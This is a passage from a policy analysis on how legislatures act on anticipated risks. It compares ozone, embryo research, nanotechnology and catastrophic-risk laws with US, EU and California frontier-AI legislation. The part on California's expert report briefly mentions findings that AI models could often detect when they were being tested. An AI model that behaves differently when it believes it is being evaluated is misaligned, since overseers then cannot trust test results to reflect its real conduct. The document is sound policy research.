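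Congress amended the Clean Air Act in August 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and so endanger people, without having to prove that damage had occurred. In March 1978 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans under older laws. The EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act, a general law on chemicals that Congress had passed in 1976.

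The bans on CFC spray cans did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, although a CFC molecule from a refrigerator does as much harm to ozone as one from a can of deodorant. The difference was that spray-can makers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, pumps or roll-ons, while refrigerator makers had no comparable substitute. Some spray-can makers had already switched as consumers turned against CFCs. The scientific agreement was the same for both uses, so it cannot by itself explain why regulators restricted only one.

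After 1978 the case for doing more seemed to weaken. In 1980 the EPA suggested limiting the remaining uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration did not pursue it. By 1984 the Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss had fallen to between 2% and 4%. International negotiations stalled because each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it had adopted in 1980, and its factories were producing well below that cap. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

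Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether the cause was chlorine, changes in air circulation or the solar cycle. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers announced results from aircraft flights that strongly implicated chlorine. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required a 50% cut by the end of the century.

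The chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, later maintained that the negotiators had worked from global projections and deliberately disregarded the Antarctic hole. An international assessment in 1986 had estimated that emissions at the 1980 rate would destroy about 9% of the ozone layer by the late twenty-first century. The hole probably made some impression on the politicians who had to approve the treaty, but it had not injured anybody, and scientists agreed least about its cause.

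Industry's position had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, but in 1986 it and the American industry's lobbying group accepted international limits. A lawsuit was forcing the EPA to decide whether to impose further controls, and American producers had good reason to prefer limits that also applied to their foreign competitors. DuPont estimated that it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Substitutes had been largely ready when the United States banned CFC sprays, but for most other uses they were only a reasonable prospect in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

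The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none in March 1988. Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that lawmakers should agree on the problem first, because the central scientific account had wide support by then. But the Academy had endorsed that account 11 years before the treaty, and in between, governments restricted only the uses that were easy to give up.

### Human embryos: a limit without an agreed reason

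Britain's law on embryo research seems to have followed the textbook order of lawmaking. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Scientists could now keep human embryos alive outside the body, but no British law specifically regulated what they did with them. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the social, ethical and legal questions this raised. The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

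The committee recommended that Parliament create an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and make it a crime to keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that time, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. A US government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

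Warnock's committee did not agree on what was wrong with using an embryo. In its report, it declined to say when a human life begins and considered instead how people ought to treat embryos. Three of its 16 members opposed all research that would destroy embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. Warnock later explained that the exact number of days mattered less than having a fixed limit. A person who thought an individual came into existence when the primitive streak appeared could accept day 14, and so could someone who only wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce.

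In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority that enforced the 14-day limit on researchers who agreed to take part. Scientists, patients and sympathetic politicians began campaigning to save the research, which they presented as a way to treat infertility and prevent inherited disease.

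In 1987 the government published a plan for legislation with two alternative clauses, one allowing embryo research and one banning it. It gave its MPs a free vote, and on 23 April 1990 the Commons chose to allow research by 364 votes to 193. Four days earlier, a London team had reported the first pregnancies from embryos whose sex it had tested to avoid passing on inherited diseases.

The sequence of inquiry, recommendation and law fits the definition-first hypothesis well, but the inquiry did not produce a shared account of the harm. The main change between 1985 and 1990 was in the argument about what society would lose if Parliament banned the research. By the time of the vote, supporters could also point to five years of voluntary licensing under nearly the same rules. The members who voted yes may have shared a narrower definition of the problem, such as uncontrolled research, so the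 case weakens the hypothesis without refuting it.

Embryo research also differs from the other cases because its opponents thought the research itself was the harm, rather than something that might lead to an accident. No experiment could therefore have settled the argument by showing that the research was safe.

### Nanotechnology: money for research and an old law for the risks

Nanotechnology involves making materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre (nanometres), where familiar substances such as silver and carbon can behave differently. Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2003. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, shows that besides promoting the technology, the act funded public education and research into what the public thought about it. Supporters worried about a backlash like the one against genetically modified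 food, which many of them blamed on public ignorance.

Legislators could agree on this without settling whether nanomaterials were dangerous, because people who expected large profits wanted research money and people who worried about damage to workers' lungs wanted studies of the risks. Federal spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, although total federal spending on nanotechnology research was about $1.7 billion that year.

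No dedicated law on the risks followed, partly because nobody could say exactly what it would regulate. Bosso describes three possibilities. A law could cover anything made of nanoscale particles, or only materials with new properties, such as silver that behaves differently at small sizes. It could also regulate particular uses, in which case a cosmetic and a solar cell might need different rules even if they contained the same particles. In a review of nearly 90 papers, he found that early writers often treated nanotechnology as unique, whereas later ones increasingly compared it with familiar hazards such as asbestos. The comparison helped regulators but weakened the argument for a separate law.

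A German sealing spray called Magic Nano, which made nearly 100 people ill and put six of them in hospital, briefly looked like nanotechnology's first disaster in April 2006. Several weeks later, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment concluded that the spray contained no nanoscale particles. In *Risk, Language, and Power* (2010), Morris, who was an EPA official, recalls sitting in a congressional hearing five months after the scare and getting emails about campaigners who were still using it to justify a moratorium.

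Magic Nano was a vivid event with a recognisable product and real victims, and campaigners already had a remedy to propose, a moratorium. But once the German institute had reported, opponents of the moratorium could easily answer the campaigners. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a genuine accident could have produced a law, though it doesn't show that one would have.

J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, made a much more detailed proposal in *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that the existing agencies could not cope with nanotechnology or later technologies, and he wanted to merge six of them into a new department with about 43,500 employees and a budget of roughly $18 billion. Manufacturers would have to write a plan for nearly every product, covering its ingredients, known hazards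 and disposal, and products with a real chance of doing harm would need approval before sale. Davies proposed this while acknowledging that nobody had documented any harm from a nanomaterial.

Officials instead tried to use the chemicals law of 1976, although it let companies keep much information confidential and put the burden of proving a risk on the government. In 2008 and 2009, the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily on their nanomaterials, but it learned little. Bosso argues that old laws, court rulings and agency habits shaped how officials understood the new risk. He expected no fundamental reform without a perceived crisis.

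That prediction was too pessimistic. In June 2016 Congress overhauled the 1976 law, partly because chemical companies had come to prefer stronger federal rules to a growing number of state rules. The new version gave the EPA more power to require tests of chemicals, including nanomaterials, but nanotechnology was not the reason for the overhaul.

### A law on global catastrophe that few people noticed

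Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. It became law six months later, although it dealt with dangers as large as human extinction.

The enacted text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. It doesn't mention AI by name, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions it as a technology that people might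 abuse in a way that creates a catastrophic risk.

The law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment with officials from more than a dozen other parts of the government. The department must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible, separate estimates of each major threat's likelihood and effects. The department must also write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The department gained almost no new authority, because the *Rules of Construction* in the U.S. Code limit any new powers to coordinating the assessments and reports.

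Almost nobody had a reason to object to such a law. The Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August 2022, with ten senators present, and found that it would have no regulatory impact. The Congressional Budget Office expected no effect on direct spending and an insignificant effect on revenue, but it did not estimate what the work would cost the government.

LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists the standalone bill as having died in the Senate. But in October 2022 the Congressional Record (2022) printed an amendment to the defence bill that included the act in a section on homeland security. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters could get their text enacted without winning a separate vote in either chamber. President Biden signed the defence bill on 23 December, less than two weeks before Portman left the Senate.

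Two former members of Congress, Carson and Rogers, had urged Congress to pass the act that year. They argued that COVID-19 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine showed the government might be underestimating grave dangers, and quoted an intelligence forecast that mentioned "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The pandemic, which had killed more than a million Americans, therefore helped to justify a study that also covered supervolcanoes and asteroids. This resembles solution-led coupling, except that the sponsors wrote their proposal after the pandemic began and designed it to cover many dangers from the start.

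The committee's version of the bill would have created an interagency committee within 90 days and required a separate report on whether the government could keep functioning after a catastrophe. The enacted law dropped both and gave the main job to existing agencies. Officials missed the December 2023 deadline. Pielke (2024) reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the department published its first assessment around 30 October 2024.

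Members of Congress agreed that somebody should study the threats, without having to agree on which was the most serious or what to do about it. Most of those who voted for the defence bill may have had no opinion on the subject. Kennedy also proposed a study in his 1976 commission bill, which died in the House, so a modest proposal can still fail. Portman and Peters had the further advantage of attaching their bill to the defence bill, which was almost certain to pass.

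### What separated the laws from the failures?

The five cases show no simple relationship between how much lawmakers agreed and whether they passed a law.

| Case | Proposal before the main decision | What lawmakers agreed on | Change that helped or hindered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Detailed guidelines from 1976 | The safety standards | Scientists became less worried and opposed the bills | No federal law |
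| Ozone | Spray bans and production caps from 1978–80 | The harm and its main cause | US industry accepted international limits | Treaty in 1987 |
| Embryo research | Committee plan from 1984 | Licences and a time limit | Researchers and patients campaigned | Act in 1990 |
| Nanotechnology | Davies's plan for a new department | The need for research | The main scare turned out to be unrelated | Research act, no dedicated risk law |
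| Global catastrophic risk | Bill from June 2022 | The need for an assessment | The defence bill offered a way through | Act in 2022 |

Congress agreed more about what to do on recombinant DNA than Parliament did about embryos in 1985, but only Parliament went on to pass a law. The 2022 act passed with the least agreement of all, because it required the least. These cases count against the idea that legislators must share a full definition of a problem before they can act. They are weaker evidence against the idea that legislators need one before imposing serious burdens, because the 2022 act imposed hardly any.

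Some problems did seem easier to act on when a solution was already available. Regulators first banned CFCs in the products that could most easily be made without them. It is less clear that cheap substitutes made anyone more willing to believe the science, because people can accept a theory for years and still refuse to pay for the remedy. In the debate over embryo research, a licensing system gave doubtful members of Parliament an option between no regulation and a ban. The recombinant DNA guidelines, however, made legislation less likely, because they worked well enough without a statute that Congress could drop the bills.

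The outcomes fit better with what the people facing regulation expected to happen without a law. American CFC producers thought they might face controls at home that their competitors would escape. British embryologists had seen the Commons vote to ban their work, so a law that permitted it under licence protected them. American molecular biologists disliked the prospect of many different local rules, but they could accept the NIH guidelines, and by 1977 many thought a federal law would be worse. Without a new law, nanotechnology companies would remain under an old one that required little of them. The 2022 act regulated no one, so nobody needed such an incentive to accept it.

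This explanation comes from five cases whose outcomes were already known, so there is a real danger that it fits them only by chance. Three of the cases ended in a law or treaty about the risk and two did not. A yes-or-no characteristic assigned to each case by coin flip would have a one in 16 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Someone who tried ten unrelated characteristics of this kind would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one that did. The cases also differ in country, decade and type of decision, and a treaty on ozone is a different kind of achievement from a reporting requirement.

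Five cases can show that lawmakers sometimes act in advance, but not how often. Comparisons within a case are better evidence about causes than comparisons between cases, because fewer other things differ. For example, refrigerators and spray cans in the United States released the same chemicals at the same time, but the country restricted the chemicals only in spray cans, where there was a cheap replacement.

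## What problem do policymakers think AI poses?

Politicians arguing about AI often have different dangers in mind, whereas those who argued about ozone or recombinant DNA had the same one in mind. American policy debates contain at least five definitions of the AI problem, and some of them imply opposite laws.

| What is going wrong | What causes it | Who is responsible | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
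| The US is losing its lead to China | A determined rival, and restraints at home | China, and anyone who slows American companies | Research money, computing power, fewer restrictions |
| AI is already harming people | Biased data, careless use, replacement of workers | Companies and agencies that use AI | Privacy rules, audits, transparency, retraining |
| People use AI for weapons or cyberattacks | Somebody's intention to do harm | The attacker, and perhaps a careless developer | Security tests, safeguards, limits on access |
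| Developers lose control of their systems | Training that produces unintended goals | The developers | Tests before release, a pause or a ban |
| Regulation is holding back a useful technology | Lawmakers reacting to imagined harms | State legislatures and foreign regulators | Preemption and lighter rules |

### Who holds each definition

By mid-2025 the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). That May, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a hearing to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Some Democrats share the concern about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Senator Chris Coons worrying that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

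R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, sees overregulation as the problem. It points out that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, and argues that a patchwork of state laws would discourage investment. In Stone's terms, the cause of this problem is inadvertent, because the lawmakers mean well. R Street objects to regulating "hypothetical future harms", but the loss of investment it predicts is also hypothetical, because the laws are not yet in force.

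People who worry about China often also worry about overregulation, since domestic rules could cause the US to lose the AI race. But the two concerns can conflict, because someone who fears China may want to restrict what American companies sell there, which is also regulation. At one of the hearings Leach studied, a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia told senators to balance national security against preserving the US lead.

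Concern about present harms is strongest in the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Half of the committees mentioned systems that work worse for some groups than for others, and often blamed biased training data. Job losses fit this causal story less well, because a company that replaces its drivers with software does so on purpose and usually legally.

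Misuse is the easiest of these dangers to explain because it has a recognisable culprit and requires no theory about AI systems' goals. Even so, fewer than one in five of the state committees mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

None of the 18 committees discussed AI systems pursuing goals of their own, though some members of Congress do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

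An event can fit more than one of these definitions. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that both parties floated proposals after cyber incidents raised fears of developers losing control of their models.

### Federal documents from 2016 to 2020

The most detailed measurement of how the US government defined the problem ends almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 documents, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government had listed as its key papers on AI strategy. He marked each paragraph for the problems, solutions, focusing events and indicators in it, then separated traditional concerns, such as economic growth and military strength, from social and ethical ones.

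Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, such as a technical advance or a military development. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars had been well publicised. Officials also paid hardly any attention to warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

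Of the 63 documents, 59 discussed innovation and 57 discussed ethics, but innovation got more space. It was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, while ethics was the most frequent in 12. The most common problem was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16% of the problems. Just over half of the solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training workers.

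Schiff suggests three reasons why ethical language rarely led to concrete proposals. Some remedies, such as redistributing wealth, went beyond what American officials would accept. Others did not seem technically feasible. The government's standards agency found broad agreement that ethics should matter in AI standards, but it was "not clear how that should be done". Finally, each agency interpreted ethics in terms of its usual work. The road safety regulator could work on self-driving cars, but no agency was responsible for inequality.

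If Schiff is right about feasibility, officials took ethical problems further when they already knew of a technical fix, as with privacy. That would lend some support to the idea that available solutions influence which problems governments take up. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because one person coded all the documents and most of them came from executive agencies, which may mention scandals less readily than elected politicians do.

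### What gets attention in Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff also studied whether the public influenced what members of Congress said about AI. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify posts and articles about innovation, ethics or international competition, then tested whether one group's weekly output rose and fell with another's.

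When public posts in a week were one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.49 more messages on AI, a 22% increase over its average of 6.66 a week. The corresponding increase was 20% for posts about innovation. It was 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but neither of these was statistically distinguishable from zero. A rise in Congress's posts went with an increase of only about 2% in the public's. A second model, of effects over the following weeks, gave similar results.

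Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics. But his results do not show that ethics posts had less effect than innovation posts. Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not representative of the public.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI posts about ethics rose from almost zero to about half, and the share about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter.

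Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She found that senators and industry witnesses shared three ideas: AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were serving the national interest by building it. The belief that development was inevitable limited the remedies senators would consider. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach is critical of the industry and illustrates her themes with quotations instead of counting them, so her study is better evidence that these ideas were present than that they dominated.

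R Street contrasts the first of those hearings, in May 2023, with the one Cruz held two years later. In 2023 senators discussed licensing AI developers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked them to regulate. By 2025 the subject was winning the race with China, and Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". R Street is probably right that the mood had changed. But the Democratic-led Judiciary Committee held the first hearing and the Republican-led Commerce Committee held the second, which may explain part of the contrast.

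*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every member of Congress. Its author used one AI model to search for each member's public statements and another to score them, partly on how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The post lists 21, seven of whom were worried mainly or only about losing to China. One of them, Republican Nancy Mace, said that if this happened, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

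The author admits that the scores are noisy, and politicians' public statements may differ from what they believe or how they vote. Still, the quotations show that two legislators can both expect very powerful AI and draw opposite conclusions. Advocates who convince a legislator that AGI is coming may therefore give that legislator a reason to want it built faster.

The closest substitute for evidence of policymakers' private opinions is a survey of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The two parties agreed more about AI's effects than about what to do. Most officials in both parties came to support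 regulation in general, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of particular policies. The survey is now more than three years old, and local officials don't vote on federal bills.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

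Each participant in the treatment groups read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

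Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. People in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

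The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about one danger makes people care less about another, at least in the short term. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, because no participant had to divide up a limited agenda. A person can worry about bias and extinction at once, but a committee that spends its only free week on extinction can't hold a hearing on bias.

Concern may also fail to lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that people were more concerned when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups and so have a practical interest in finding effective messages, but their conclusion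 agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely.

### What do the polls measure?

Americans in both parties are worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of people polled said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives a similar figure of 63% for February, with 16% not sure. A YouGov poll (2026) at the start of June found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

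Many also want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Republicans in a June and July survey of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43% of the people who expected AI's effects to be "very positive".

None of these questions is about what causes the harm. In the October story, a truck driver in Minnesota said he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who fears superintelligence could also answer "too fast", but a law to protect truck drivers' jobs would do little about superintelligence.

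Questions about priorities are a bit more informative. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the pollster's own account of the October results, reports that eight in ten respondents rated protecting workers as an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government, and about the same share said this of keeping AI under human control. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The public's priorities are therefore quite different from the ones R Street found in Congress in 2025.

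But "human control" is ambiguous. One person may take it to mean preventing an AI system from escaping its developers, and another may take it to mean having a doctor check an AI's diagnosis. People could also rate every goal as very important, so the poll does not show which they would give up if they had to choose. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. This is closer to agreement on a particular harm, but it does not show agreement on what to do about it.

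Politicians can read such polls as evidence of a national mood in favour of doing something about AI, but they would find it much harder to tell from the polls which bill to support.

### Does disagreement among experts prevent recognition?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a *Nature* editorial that year urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI was already causing harm. If experts disagree about whether a danger deserves attention, legislators have an excuse to ignore it.

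The state committees are the best evidence that this happens. AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones came up in 48% of the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison, and no committee mentioned it. But the researchers chose that literature because it classifies AI risks, so it would be expected to cover more of them than a state report. The committees may also have had simpler reasons for leaving the subject out. Eleven of the 18 had economic growth among their aims, and a state that wants to attract AI companies has little reason to dwell on extinction. Lack of knowledge may matter too, since 52% of local officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI.

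Governments paid much more attention to AI in 2023, even as experts quarrelled in public. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Most of these were not about catastrophe, but the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing extinction, as *Big bang, low bar* points out in a reply to the *Nature* editorial. The British government also held a summit on AI safety that November.

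Even sceptical politicians sometimes acknowledged the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a committee in Britain's House of Lords that thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract from nearer problems. The committee still accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators. It disagreed with more worried experts mainly about how likely catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved.

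Expert disagreement did not stop governments from recognising that they should act on AI, but it probably helped keep catastrophic risk low on their list of priorities, since an opponent of a law on catastrophe only has to persuade busy legislators that another AI problem is more urgent. Legislators can still raise loss of control while discussing another issue. At a House hearing about competition with China, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes the Republican Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

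## How did the European Union, California and New York pass laws on frontier AI?

Three legislatures passed laws on the most capable AI models despite disagreements over what is wrong with AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York followed in 2025. California offers the best comparison because its governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another by the same senator exactly a year later.

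### The European Union: new rules in an old bill

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and imposing safety requirements on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have no single use, so the draft placed few duties on the companies that develop them.

National governments noticed this gap before most of the public had heard of such models. In early December 2022 the Council, which represents those governments, adopted a position that would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier, too late to have prompted the Council's position. The attention ChatGPT then drew did influence the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany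 and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached an agreement in December 2023, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

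For most language models, a common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above. Lawmakers used computing power as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a stand-in for danger, so a model can cross the threshold without the extra trillion tokens making it dangerous.

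*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary. They are imperfect because they divide models into two groups, while most risks rise gradually. The report notes that the EU regulator can also consider other evidence, such as a model's test results or its number of business users, and that a scientific panel can alert the regulator to dangerous models below the threshold.

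European lawmakers did not have to agree on what the systemic risk was, because the Act defines it broadly enough to include harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its introductory recitals mention help with chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. A member of Parliament who feared biased models and one who feared uncontrollable ones could both find their concern in the text. Members voted on the whole Act, so the 523 to 46 result is little evidence that they agreed on the risk.

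This counts against the definition-first hypothesis. The ready-solution hypothesis does not fit well either, since negotiators wrote most of the rules for the largest models after attention had risen. They did already have a bill halfway through the legislative process, and the European elections of June 2024 gave them a deadline. The separate-development hypothesis fits best, although the negotiators did more of the design work during the policy window than Kingdon's theory would suggest.

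The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses, but its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Bustamante, the California Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Wiener weakened it in August on industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, with more senators opposed than in May even though the bill was weaker.

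The bill would still have placed heavy duties on developers. Under the late version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, developers would have needed, before training a model, the ability to shut it down. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

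The bill split people who usually agree. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters, along with Hollywood actors and unions. The bill's opponents included Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats in Congress. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

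Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He mainly objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Senator Wiener's office replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

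By the time of the veto, both chambers and the governor had accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and that the state should act before one happened. As with the oil spill bills, this agreement was not enough to produce a law. That outcome is compatible with the definition-first hypothesis.

### The expert report

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

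California's report on frontier AI did not settle what the problem was, as the textbook order of policymaking would have required. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, found clear evidence of scams, biased systems and privacy violations. They described the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought harm on the scale of a whole society could come within months.

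The evidence had become stronger since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also found that models could often detect when someone was testing them. But the report did not use this evidence to endorse either side's forecast.

Instead, Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that would produce more evidence. They wanted companies to publish more about their models' risks and safeguards, report harmful incidents to the government and protect employees who raise concerns. They also wanted outsiders to be able to evaluate the models safely. Someone who expected a catastrophe could support these policies as an early warning system, and a sceptic could support them as a way to find out whether the warnings were exaggerated. Research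 funding had suited Congress for a similar reason when it could not tell whether nanomaterials were dangerous.

### Did California redefine the problem or cut back the remedy?

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, five months before the final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he amended it the month after the report came out to include the report's findings on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September. Readers can compare the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* with the vetoed bill.

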